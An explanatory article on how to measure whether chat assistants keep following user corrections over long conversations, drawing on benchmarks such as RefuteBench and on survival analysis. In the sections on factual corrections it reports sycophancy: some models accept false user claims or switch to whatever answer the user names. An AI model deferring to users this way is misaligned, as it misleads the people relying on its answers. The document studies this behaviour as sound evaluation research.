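# Measuring how long user corrections persist across extended conversations

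## What it means for a correction to last

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People steer these assistants in ordinary words, often partway through a conversation. A correction is a user message, sent after the model has answered, that tells it to behave differently from then on.

Suppose a user is planning a kitchen renovation, and the assistant's first three answers are bulleted lists. In the fourth message, the user asks it to stop using bullet points and to write in paragraphs from now on. The assistant apologises, agrees, and rewrites its last answer as prose. The conversation moves on to tiles, the order of the plumbing and electrical work, and whether to keep the old sink. Twenty turns after the correction, the user asks what to look for in a contractor's quote, and the assistant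 replies with a bulleted list, although the user had not withdrawn the request and the question did not require a list.

If a user tells a model to use prose instead of lists, and it later uses a list while that correction is still in force, the failure is a lapse. It is also a relapse, because the behaviour the user had forbidden came back. Persistence is the share of later occasions where an accepted correction applies and the model follows it, out of all later occasions where it applies. If the model wrote its other nineteen answers in prose, persistence is 95%. That is a high score, but the user will probably feel that the model forgot the correction.

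### What the model reads at each turn

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. At each turn, the input is the entire earlier conversation, including the model's replies, plus the new message. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The limit is up to a million tokens for current Claude models, according to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation.

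Only the transcript carries over from one turn to the next. OpenAI tells developers that each text generation request is "independent and stateless". An application can resend the transcript or have OpenAI's servers supply a stored copy. Either way, OpenAI bills the earlier tokens as input again.

A correction has to persist through the transcript because the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any input, do not change during a chat. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* likens a deployed model to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to check his notes. Hernández-Lobato (2026) explains in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* that a conventional model cannot learn from corrections, so they stay in the prompt and the model re-reads them at every request. He proposes an architecture that would instead write such material into the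 weights during a session. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a future coding assistant whose weights update whenever a user corrects it, and contrasts this with today's practice of freezing the weights before release.

When the user asks about the contractor's quote, the assistant is processing a transcript in which, much earlier, the user asked for no bullet points and the assistant agreed. It is not recalling a promise. If turns average 400 tokens, about 9,000 tokens come before the question, and the correction makes up perhaps 25 of them. For each token it produces, the model uses an operation called attention, which gives every earlier token a share of a fixed total and draws information from each in proportion to its share. A correction from twenty turns back can affect the next answer only through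 the shares given to it or to later text that already reflects it.

Nine thousand tokens is under 1% of a million-token window, so the kitchen correction is still in the model's input. In a much longer conversation, it might not be. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can discard the oldest messages first, and for long conversations it recommends compaction, which replaces earlier history with a summary. A correction can also remain in the input but have no effect, which is a different problem. This can happen well before the window is full. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

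The system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message, usually from the developer who deploys the model. It takes up room in the context window like everything else. Anthropic's *System Prompts* reproduces the ones used in the Claude app. Under the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude should always comply if a person asks for no bullet points, which is almost exactly the kitchen case. The same prompt mentions a reminder that Anthropic can add to the end of a user's message to help the model remember its instructions over long conversations. This suggests Anthropic did not trust the model to keep following instructions at the top without help.

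A new chat starts with an empty transcript, so a correction is lost unless a memory feature has stored it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes several such stores, including saved memories, past chats and custom instructions written by the user. Memory does not retain every detail, and ChatGPT selects which of the available information is relevant to a given response. For anything a user always wants remembered, OpenAI recommends a saved memory, which stays until the user deletes it. Temporary chats create no memories. Even when a correction is remembered, the memory feature only adds text to the model's context and does not change its weights.

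### Facts, habits and how long an instruction is meant to run

Correcting what a model believes differs from correcting how it behaves. A wrong date can be checked against facts outside the conversation, but whether to use bullet points depends on what the user wants. *RefuteBench* (Yan, Luo and Zhang, 2024) tested both kinds of correction. Its factual corrections were deliberately false, such as the claim that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, and its behavioural ones told models how to write emails. The early-2024 version of ChatGPT accepted 6.5% of the factual corrections and 92% of the email instructions. The low figure is not obviously a fault, because the factual corrections were false.

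True factual corrections that include the answer do much better. In *Not One Belief* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had answered 81 trivia questions wrongly twice in a row. Asking again, up to the tenth turn, fixed three of them. Supplying the right answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. The answer gave the model information it lacked, whereas the kitchen user's assistant could already write paragraphs and has to keep doing so in every answer, even on subjects where it would ordinarily produce a list.

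Some instructions are also meant to be temporary. *RefuteBench 2.0* (Yan, Luo and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes "transient" corrections, which apply only to the current answer (make this translation more formal), from "persistent" ones, which also apply to later requests (when translating customer reviews, highlight the issues). A bare "no bullet points, please" could be either, so an assistant that used lists again in its next answer would not clearly have disobeyed. The kitchen user's "from now on" matters because it marks the correction as persistent.

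### Why a correction is not just a late rule

When the user bans bullet points in the fourth message, the transcript already contains three bulleted lists, which remain there after the correction. If the user had banned them in the opening message, the model would have started with the instruction and no earlier lists.

The lists also show that the ban requires a real change. A rule against bullet points requires none from a model that was going to write prose anyway. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the two situations by collecting each model's answer to a question without formatting instructions, then checking which later requirements conflicted with that answer. The distinction changed the rankings. Qwen3.6-27B scored slightly below DeepSeek-V4-Pro at meeting every requirement in an instruction (65.5% against 66.4%), but above it on a combined score for requirements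 that conflicted with each model's own formatting (47.8% against 44.8%). These were single-turn tests, so no model could see its earlier answer. Still, although an opening rule may require no change, a correction almost always does, because the user sends it after seeing the unwanted behaviour.

Defaults also change between releases. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared leaked prompts for two versions of Claude. The formatting section for Fable 5 strongly discourages bullets. The Fable 5.1 section is more relaxed about them and adds a line about always honouring a request to avoid them. The same user message could therefore be a correction to one version and redundant for the other.

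Models are also good at imitating patterns in their input, and their own past answers can serve as examples. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes a maze experiment in which agents had the same position and task but a good or bad record of four opening steps. The difference affected the next sixty steps, even after the software had dropped the opening steps from the context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models made more new mistakes when experimenters altered the chat history to contain more old ones. Larger models did this too. Qwen3 models with "thinking" enabled, which write out reasoning before they answer, did not show this effect, even when the entire history was wrong. This is a serious counterexample, though it concerns errors in carrying out a task and not habits of style.

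*IHEval* (2025) tested how well models follow formatting rules. As more of the input conflicted with a rule in the system prompt, scores for following the rule fell from 79.6 to 68.9 and then to 59.5. Conflicts with either an earlier model response or an earlier user instruction could lower the score. Removing the conflicting text seems to help. In *In-Place Feedback* (2025), models took up corrections more reliably in later turns when the user edited the faulty answer itself than when the user added a message below it. The paper's explanation is that editing leaves less outdated reasoning to interfere.

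Phrasing a request as a change may itself lower a model's accuracy. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compares identical final tasks, either stated directly or presented as a revision of something else. Within a single turn, the revision lowered accuracy by 5.74 percentage points, averaged over eight models. Over several turns, an accepted change lowered accuracy by 5.55 points, but a clarification that changed nothing lowered it by 4.43, so most of that loss came from the extra conversation.

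*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing early and late rules. In its fifty-turn conversations, a constraint, meaning a checkable rule on the model's answers, either stayed in force from the first message or was replaced every five or ten turns. Each new rule brought accuracy back to about its first-turn level, but accuracy then often fell faster than it had after the first turn. The new rules arrived on a schedule rather than in response to a bad answer, so they only partly resemble the kitchen correction. Still, the results fit the pattern of a late instruction working well at first and wearing off sooner.

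The correction's early strength is unsurprising because training typically teaches models to follow the latest instruction when a user changes a request, as *IHEval* points out. The later decline is harder to explain by imitation alone. By the time the bullets return, the kitchen transcript contains three bulleted answers and twenty in prose, counting the rewrite, so a model that only copied its earlier answers should have continued in prose. Earlier replies can help as well as hinder, and *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that the effect of neutralising one of them did not depend simply on how recent it was.

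### Four events behind one "understood"

A correction can succeed or fail at four separate points. To succeed at all four, the model must accept the correction (in words or by redoing its answer), apply it at the next opportunity, keep applying it after the conversation has moved to other topics, and extend it to new cases, such as a contractor's quote when the original complaint was about an answer on flooring.

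*RefuteBench* has a measurement for each. After the correction, the experimenters either repeated the original request or made a different one to which the correction also applied, and they did so immediately or after three unrelated exchanges. The results for email writing, in percent, were:

| Model | Accepted | Same request, at once | Same request, later | New request, at once | New request, later |
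|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98 | 81 | 59 | 70 | 42 |
| Claude-2 | 95 | 68 | 39 | 54 | 17 |
| ChatGPT | 92 | 47 | 30 | 50 | 11 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 82 | 42 | 2 | 22 | 2 |

These models are long out of date, so their figures shouldn't be used to predict how current models behave. *RefuteBench 2.0* found that newer models no longer refused corrections outright, but still followed them less closely as the conversation went on. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's score for following a persistent correction in summaries dropped from 4.77 to 3.53 after three unrelated queries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in translation dropped only slightly, from 4.83 to 4.71.

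The older table is still the clearest demonstration that acceptance and persistence can differ. GPT-4 accepted 98 of 100 email corrections but followed 59 of them three exchanges later, so at least 39 accepted corrections had lapsed by then. The later rate can also be higher. In translation, a small model called ALPACA-7B accepted only 6.8% of corrections but followed 29.4% when the same request came again.

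Across the seven models that Yan and colleagues tested, those that accepted more corrections also tended to follow more of them, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.92 depending on the task. But a model acknowledges a correction when the correction is the newest text in its input, and the acknowledgement doesn't change the model's weights. LLaMA-2-13B apologised and agreed that DiCaprio was Syrian. When asked again, it apologised and said he was American. Likewise, the kitchen assistant's "understood" shows only how the model responded at turn 4. At turn 24, the same weights process a much longer text, and the "understood" is a small part of it.

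## Building a test: correct, wait, ask again

Since the assistant's "understood" at turn 4 reveals so little about turn 24, anyone who wants to measure persistence has to let the conversation run on and then check. For the kitchen correction, the test would go like this:

1. Ask a question that the model answers with a bulleted list.
2. Tell it to write in prose from now on.
3. Check for acceptance, both in the model's reply and in its rewritten answer.
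4. Continue with filler turns, exchanges that create a delay between the correction and the test.
5. Send a probe, meaning a later request whose answer shows whether the correction still holds. The question about the contractor's quote is one.

Every step involves choices, and some of them can create a lapse or hide one.

### Getting a real correction

Step 1 is easy to skip, but if the model was already writing prose before the correction, prose twenty turns later doesn't show that the correction persisted. For *RefuteBench*, Yan and colleagues prepared several candidate corrections for each request and discarded any that the model's first answer already satisfied. Every model therefore had to change something, although different models received different corrections.

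To measure acceptance, a tester needs to check both whether the model acknowledges a correction and whether it revises its work, because it can do one without the other. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that in coding tasks, models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections but revised their work for only 86.4%. In writing tasks, they acknowledged 84.0% and revised for 94.3%, so they sometimes made the change without acknowledging the correction. A tester who counted only acknowledgements would overestimate acceptance in coding and underestimate it in writing.

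### Filling the wait

The simplest filler is unrelated to the correction, like the ordinary requests Yan and colleagues used from a public set of test instructions. Related filler is closer to how people work, since the kitchen user keeps asking about the kitchen. But each related answer can also follow or break the correction, and it then stays in the transcript as an example for the next answer, so a lapse at turn 24 might have begun at turn 9.

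A fixed script for the user's messages makes comparison fair because every model gets the same ones, but it can't respond to what the model wrote. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) uses a scripted software investigation in which the user, from the sixth turn on, only asks the model to continue and to suggest what to look at next.

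A second language model can play the user instead. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. This makes the conversation more natural, but a simulated user that writes in lists, for example, might encourage the chatbot to do the same. Li and colleagues therefore also ran conversations in which the simulated user's system prompt was blank. A designer can also try to make the filler nearly empty. One of the prompts in *Useless but Safe?* (2026) allows the simulated user only to hesitate ("Hmm," or "Let me think...") and forbids questions, new information and any restatement of the request.

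### Asking again without a reminder

The probe can repeat the original request or make a new one that the correction also covers. If it repeats the request, the model may be able to pass by copying a corrected answer already in the transcript. A new request requires the model to apply the correction. *RefuteBench* tested email corrections with another email of the same kind, and translation corrections with another sentence from the same document containing the same word. It tested factual corrections with questions that depended on the changed fact, such as the currency used in Leonardo DiCaprio's supposed country of citizenship. Such questions add a step of reasoning, so a wrong answer isn't necessarily a lapse.

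The probe also must not restate the correction. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) measured how much a restatement can distort a test. Agents scored 0.697 when the user's requirements stayed the same throughout and 0.594 when the requirements changed and the closing message did not restate the request. When the closing message did restate it, they scored 0.720, which hid the drop caused by the changes.

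Even a neutral probe affects what comes after it, because the answer stays in the transcript as another good or bad example. Forking the conversation avoids this. The tester copies the transcript, sends the probe to the copy, records the answer, and continues the original without the probe. Li and colleagues did this at every round by replacing the user's actual message with the probe question. For example, they asked a chatbot instructed to reply in French what a tourist should do in London. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) used forked copies to ask models to restate their rules after each of the first five turns. That request would have been a strong reminder if it had stayed in the conversation. Gamage instead ran separate conversations for each of six lengths, from 5 to 25 turns. This takes more computation, but no conversation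 contains an earlier probe.

### What to compare the answer with

A single persistence figure is hard to interpret without comparison conversations, most obviously ones that leave out the correction. If an uncorrected model would answer the contractor question in prose 70% of the time, a corrected model that does so 75% of the time has kept very little of the correction. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) made this kind of comparison by planting errors in responses and having Gemini 3 Flash revise them. The model fixed 90.9% when feedback pointed out the problem without giving the answer, and 81.7% with no feedback.

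At the other extreme, the experimenter can put the correction right before the probe to measure whether the model can comply at all. In *RefuteBench*, LLaMA-2-7B followed 12% of email corrections when the same request was repeated immediately and 2% after three unrelated exchanges, so the wait did not cause most of its failures.

Extra conversation can lower performance even when there is no correction to forget, so the comparison also needs the same amount of filler. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, four rounds of neutral clarification lowered accuracy by 3.50 points after an accepted change, and by 8.13 points in conversations where the user had never proposed a change. The extra talk could therefore account for the whole 3.50-point loss, which would otherwise look like the change wearing off.

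Matching the filler is difficult. *When Users Change Their Minds* includes a control in which the user states the final requirements at the start and afterwards only confirms that nothing has changed. The control has the same number of turns as the conversations with changing requirements, and the user's messages have a similar total length (13,200 characters on average, against 14,600). On most kinds of task, the control's scores were much closer to those of a single-message version than the changing conversations' scores were, which is evidence against length being the main cause of the gap.

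Gamage tried to separate the effect of text length from the effect of content by adding twenty descriptions of cloud software tools to some conversations and twenty neutral descriptions to others. The neutral ones were longer, averaging 620 tokens against 482. If models failed more often with the cloud tools, length could not explain the difference, but equal failure rates would be ambiguous. Only two of the twelve models were tested with the neutral descriptions.

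New demands are another confounder. A kitchen user who asks for "a quick overview of the tile options" is almost asking for a list. Kruthof compared conversations in which the user repeatedly asked for improvements to a research proposal ("Make it more novel") with conversations in which the user only said "Continue." Both kinds had the same number of turns, so the number of turns can't explain a difference between them.

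A test can vary how much of the conversation history the model sees. *In-Place Feedback* regenerated answers after cutting the transcript down to the problem, the latest answer and the latest feedback. Models given the full history were better at preserving what they had already got right, and this advantage grew in later turns. However, the full history eventually made Gemma and Llama models worse at extending their reasoning beyond what the feedback said.

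The length of a conversation is also different from the gap between a correction and the question that tests it. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) compared conversations of equal length, about 142,000 tokens, and found that models followed a user's stated preference less well when more of the unrelated material came after it. But *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) moved a preference around inside a fixed 100-turn conversation, and two Claude 3 models did worst when it was near turn 50 and better when it was at the beginning, where the gap was longest. Both experiments used preferences, not corrections, but the second result suggests that models may follow corrections poorly, because a correction can't be the opening message and often ends up in the middle of a long conversation.

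### RefuteBench, the first direct test

*RefuteBench* was the first benchmark built around corrections. Besides emails, it had two other tasks: answering factual questions and translating from English into Chinese or Hebrew. GPT-4's results, in percent, show how much the task matters ("later" again means after three unrelated exchanges):

| Task | Accepted | Same request, at once | Same request, later | New request, at once | New request, later |
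|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 83 | 95 | 95 | 73 | 70 |
| Translation | 66 | 56 | 52 | 47 | 33 |
| Emails | 98 | 81 | 59 | 70 | 42 |

After three unrelated exchanges, GPT-4's rate of applying corrections fell by 22 points on a repeated email request and 28 on a new one, but barely changed on a repeated factual question. Claude-2 also retained factual corrections (97% immediately, 95% later), but in translation its rate fell from 72% to 31% on the same sentence and from 63% to 18% on a new one. So even for one model, how long a correction lasted varied by task. In further runs, the rates kept falling as Yan and colleagues added more unrelated exchanges.

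The false corrections make the factual results hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues call ChatGPT and Mistral-7B stubborn for rejecting nearly all of them, but the two models may just have been giving correct answers. GPT-4's high score is also hard to interpret, because the experimenters told it to "adopt the knowledge", which it could have taken as a request to go along with false claims. The translation task has a milder version of the problem, since the pool of corrections included words chosen at random from the target language. The email results are the easiest to interpret, because the signature and the language are the user's choice.

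*RefuteBench* also lacks uncorrected conversations as a baseline, which affects its comparison between repeated and new requests. In translation, ChatGPT followed 15.7% of corrections when immediately asked to translate the same sentence again, but 33.4% when given a different sentence. This gap more likely comes from how the experimenters selected corrections than from corrections working better on new sentences. They chose corrections that the first translation did not satisfy, but did not apply this filter to the second sentence, where the model may have used the requested word anyway.

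Corrections may persist better through related filler than through unrelated filler. In a separate test, the user made four email requests of the same kind and gave several corrections along the way. GPT-4 followed 73% of the applicable corrections, against 42% on a new email after three unrelated exchanges. For Claude-2 the figures were 36% and 17%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the longer test left out corrections about which language to use. Still, applying a correction repeatedly may help a model keep following it.

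Whether acceptance predicts later use is less clear than the correlations across the seven models suggest. The highest, 0.92, was for factual questions, followed by 0.68 for emails and 0.58 for translation. Yan and colleagues conclude that early acceptance is crucial, but these numbers deserve much less weight, for several reasons:

- The highest one comes from the task with false corrections, where two models rejected nearly everything and so produced much of the correlation by themselves.
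- With seven models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.75 to pass the usual 5% test of significance, and the other two don't.
- All three describe the very next answer, with no filler at all. The published email figures give a correlation of 0.64 after three unrelated exchanges, which is similar but rests on the same seven models.
- They compare models with each other. A user has one model, and wants to know whether the corrections it accepted are the ones it will follow.

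### Simulated critics in RefuteBench 2.0

The corrections in the first benchmark came from templates, and human annotators rated them 2.36 out of 5 for sounding human and 1.86 for being appropriate. For *RefuteBench 2.0*, Yan and colleagues had LLaMA-3.1-70B play a dissatisfied user who responds to the model's actual answer, and those corrections scored 4.08 and 3.82. GPT-4o was unsuitable for the role because it stayed polite and helpful even when told to make vague, emotional complaints.

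Simple word matching can't check free-form corrections, so the benchmark uses a judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer follows a rule. The judge, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored each answer from 1 to 5. On 100 translation examples, its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human scores, close to the 0.84 between the two humans. The correlation for LLaMA-3.1-70B was only 0.05, so a poor choice of judge would have made the results worthless. Yan and colleagues did not repeat this check for summaries or longer writing.

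The test of persistent corrections consisted of a request, a correction, three unrelated requests and then the original request again. With the replies, that makes twelve messages, or six turns. In the test of one-off corrections, the simulated user criticised the same piece of work three times, and the judge checked whether the last version still satisfied the first criticism. The table gives the points lost between the first check and the last:

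| Model | Persistent: translation | Persistent: summary | Persistent: writing | One-off: translation | One-off: summary | One-off: writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.11 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.32 | 1.09 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
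| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.61 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 0.34 | 1.45 | 0.99 |

Every model's score fell on every task, but the rankings nearly reversed between the two kinds of follow-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the smallest average loss after unrelated requests and the second largest after further criticism, while Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest after further criticism and the second largest after unrelated requests. Unrelated requests mostly add delay, whereas new criticisms can compete with the old one, and a model that handles one well may handle the other badly. The starting score also matters. LLaMA-3.1-70B lost only 0.15 points in translation, but it started at 3.49, so it was never following those corrections very well.

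Yan and colleagues also found that performance on the original task declined. GPT-4o's translation score fell from 4.93 to 2.73 after three one-off corrections. They describe this as forgetting, but some of the decline looks more like compliance with the user's demands. In one of their examples, the simulated user demanded more of an atmosphere of terrifying alien thoughts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned a single sentence into a gothic paragraph.

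A more important limitation is that the persistent test only repeated the original request, with the corrected answer still in the transcript. Models could copy that answer, but they often lost points anyway. The test does not show how they would have done on new requests.

### Acceptance in more recent models

More recent models differ a lot in how they respond to doubt. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models about 5,100 maths problems, roughly half of them unsolvable. They then questioned every answer in three ways: "Are you sure?", "Are you sure?" with the model's answer quoted back, and "Shouldn't it be 36?"

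On the solvable problems, GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its right answers, but also more than 70% of its wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its right answers and corrected between 12% and 24% of its wrong ones, though it had only about fifty to correct. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected 62% to 70% of its errors but kept only 57% to 69% of its right answers. (The paper's appendix gives a final accuracy for DeepSeek of 37%, lower than those rates imply, so the direction is safer than the exact figures.)

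When the user suggested 36, which was never the right answer to a solvable problem, Mistral-7B replaced 79% of its wrong answers with different wrong answers. A benchmark that counted any change as acceptance would have given the model credit for these changes.

*Not One Belief* separates the objection from the information that comes with it. Qwen2.5-7B had answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly and 81 incorrectly. The experimenter then tried different replies on the same answers:

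| User's reply | Errors fixed (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Says the answer is wrong, offers nothing else | 12 | 71 |
| Says it is wrong and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Just states the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Just states a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

The model moved towards whatever answer the user named, true or false, and telling it that it was wrong had little additional effect. The pattern held for 27 everyday paraphrases of these replies. Some models were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phi-4 fixed 50 errors when the user supplied the right answer, and abandoned only 8 right answers when the user argued for a wrong one.

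In repeat experiments on four models, supplying the right answer still fixed most persistent errors, while asking again fixed almost none. The automatic scorer rated Mistral-7B too highly because it counted a reply as correct if it named the right answer, even when the reply rejected that answer. When a language model judged the full replies instead, one of Mistral's rates dropped from 72% to 55%. All the models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

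These results weaken the case for the old factual task in *RefuteBench*. A model can accept a false correction because it defers to the user, or reject it because it knows the right answer, so acceptance of a factual correction is hard to interpret unless the test includes both true and false ones.

Both 2026 studies scored the reply immediately after the user's objection, with no filler turns. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether coding agents apply earlier corrections to later tasks. In a diagnostic built from real interactions, agents using the memory tool Mem0 still failed 57.5% of the applicable preference checks. To evaluate their own system, Zhou and colleagues froze everything it had learned from earlier corrections, then gave it new tasks with no further help from the user.

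## Turning answers into a measure of duration

Each probe gives a yes-or-no result for whether the answer followed the correction. To measure how long corrections last, a tester has to combine many of these results from different distances after the correction.

The basic quantity is persistence at depth k. This is the probability that the model follows a correction k turns later, given that it accepted the correction and applied it at the first opportunity:

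P(k) = Pr(follows the correction k turns later | accepted and first applied)

In a hypothetical test of 200 conversations, the model accepts and initially applies the correction in 160. Twenty turns later, it follows the correction in 112 of those 160 and happens to follow it in 10 of the other 40. Persistence at depth 20 is 112/160, or 70%. Including all 200 conversations would give 122/200, or 61%, but that figure mixes cases where the model stopped following the correction with cases where it never adopted it.

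Published averages often don't allow this calculation. In the *RefuteBench* email test, GPT-4 followed 81 of 100 corrections immediately and 59 after three unrelated exchanges. Persistence was therefore between 49% (40/81), if all 19 initial failures later turned into successes, and 73% (59/81), if none did. Calculating the exact figure requires the results for individual corrections.

Counting only the corrections a model applied at first can also make a weak model look better than it is. A model that applies only the easiest corrections will probably keep a high share of them, so reports of persistence should include the initial success rate. A comparison between two models would be fairer if it used only the corrections that both applied at first.

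### Behaviour that would have occurred anyway

Suppose persistence at depth 20 is 70%, but uncorrected copies of the same conversations produce prose 40% of the time (both numbers are invented). The correction could only have made a difference in the other 60%. The adjusted figure is the improvement divided by the room for improvement:

(0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50

So the correction still works in half of the cases where it was needed, assuming it never turns an answer that would have been prose into a list.

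In *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, Zhu (2026) subtracts without dividing, which would give 30 percentage points here. Zhu gets the comparison rate by replacing the text of a rule with a neutral placeholder of the same length in the same position. On ten rules, this method and simply deleting the rule agreed no better than chance.

Division becomes unreliable when the uncorrected rate is high. If a model writes prose 95% of the time anyway, an observed rate of 96% gives an adjusted figure of 20%, and 97% gives 40%, so one percentage point of noise doubles the result. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026), which measures whether models go back to rules the user has withdrawn, avoids a similar problem by counting only rules that the model's unconstrained answers satisfy at most 10% of the time.

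### Survival curves and half-lives

Persistence at one depth doesn't show when the lapses happened. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event such as death, can. Here the event is the first lapse. The hazard at turn t, h(t), is the probability that the first lapse happens at that turn, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through k turns without a lapse is the product of the chances of getting through each one:

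S(k) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(k))

Some conversations end before any lapse. The tester knows that the correction lasted at least that long, but not how much longer it would have lasted. Statisticians call such a case censored. The Kaplan-Meier estimate handles censoring by dividing the lapses at each point by the number of conversations still under observation and free of lapses. Here is an invented example with 100 conversations:

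| Turns after correction | Still at risk | First lapses | Share getting through | Survival estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 70 | 14 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 40 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Twenty conversations ended without a lapse between the first two checks, and sixteen between the last two. Counting all 36 as successes gives a survival rate of 66%, and excluding them gives 47%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is 54%, but it is valid only if the conversations that ended early were no more likely to lapse than the ones that continued. That would be false if annoyed users tended to leave just before a lapse.

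If the hazard is the same at every turn, one number describes the whole survival curve. With a hazard of 2% per turn, survival after k turns is 0.98^k, which reaches one half at ln(0.5)/ln(0.98), or about 34 turns. Even with this half-life, survival falls below 95% by the third turn and below 80% by the twelfth. Ord makes the same point about AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Under a constant hazard, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time.

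There is little reason to assume that the hazard is constant for corrections. Ord himself later concluded that the hazard for agents falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the hazard in pooled data can fall even when each individual hazard stays constant. Suppose half of all corrections have a constant hazard of 10% per turn and half have 1% (invented numbers again). The pooled hazard starts at 5.5% and drops to about 2.2% after twenty turns, because by then most of the corrections with a 10% hazard have lapsed.

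Zhao's remedy is to run the same item more than once. If each correction has its own constant hazard, the chance that it survives ten turns in both of two independent runs equals the chance that it survives twenty turns in one run. This still holds after averaging over fragile and robust corrections, and both figures are 47% in the invented example. A higher two-run figure would be evidence against a constant or falling hazard. Zhao applied this to agent runs published by METR, a group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In one release of the data, the results for five frontier models were evidence against a falling hazard. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained its human completion times. Corrections are easier to test this way because the same correction can be observed at many depths, whereas each agent task has only one length.

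Some declines happen mostly in a single turn. Kruthof's *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) scored Gemini Flash-Lite after each of five turns while a user kept pressing for improvements. The second turn accounted for 88% of the model's total decline in following the rules, and its scores then levelled off. A half-life fitted to those scores would predict further losses that did not occur.

### What published survival analyses have modelled

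The best-known survival analysis of multi-turn consistency, *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), measured how long nine models kept a correct answer through up to eight follow-ups designed to make them change it, such as appeals to expert opinion or an impolite tone. These follow-ups are close to the opposite of corrections. The event was the first answer inconsistent with the original one. The researchers dropped conversations that began with a wrong answer, which corresponds to the condition in P(k), and treated conversations still consistent after the eighth follow-up as censored. Their data covered 36,951 turns.

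They compared several kinds of model for predicting when the failure would occur. A Cox model assumes that a risk factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every turn, while an accelerated failure time model assumes it stretches or shortens the time to failure. Both kinds ranked conversations well by risk, but the accelerated failure time models had about half the error in their predicted probabilities (0.18 against 0.34). Abrupt changes from one prompt to the next were associated with a higher hazard, and their effect varied across turns.

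The paper also reports that a larger total change over the conversation was protective, but this is less convincing. Longer conversations have more time to accumulate change, which could create part of the effect in models that summarise whole conversations. The paper also describes its high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

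None of these hazards can substitute for the hazard of a lapse. The models in this study failed by giving in to a user who was wrong, whereas a model lapses when it stops following a user's legitimate request. A very compliant model might often give in to wrong users but rarely lapse.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) uses a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the episode, or wait for a larger one. The agent took the small reward in 17.6% of 84,540 runs, and about a third of these failures (6.2% of all runs) came at the start. Because most agents never failed, the survival curve never fell to one half, so there was no half-life to report. The paper instead reports the restricted mean survival time, the area under the curve up to the last step, which was 16.5 steps.

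*One Battle After Another* (2025) is closer to ordinary instruction following. It tracked the share of conversations still active as a simulated user added instructions and lost patience with failures. Half of the conversations had ended by about turn 15 for the best models and by about turn 10 for the others. The end of a conversation reflects failures on many instructions, so it doesn't show how long a model followed any single one.

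### First lapse and current compliance

Failure is final in the marshmallow experiment, but a model that slips into bullet points can return to prose in its next answer. The share of conversations without any lapse can therefore differ greatly from prevalence, which is the share following the correction at a given moment.

If a model follows a correction 95% of the time at every depth, and each answer is independent of the others, prevalence stays at 95% and the correction is not wearing off. Yet only 36% of conversations would go twenty answers without a lapse, and the survival curve's half-life would be between 13 and 14 turns. The kitchen assistant, which gave nineteen prose answers and one list, could be such a model.

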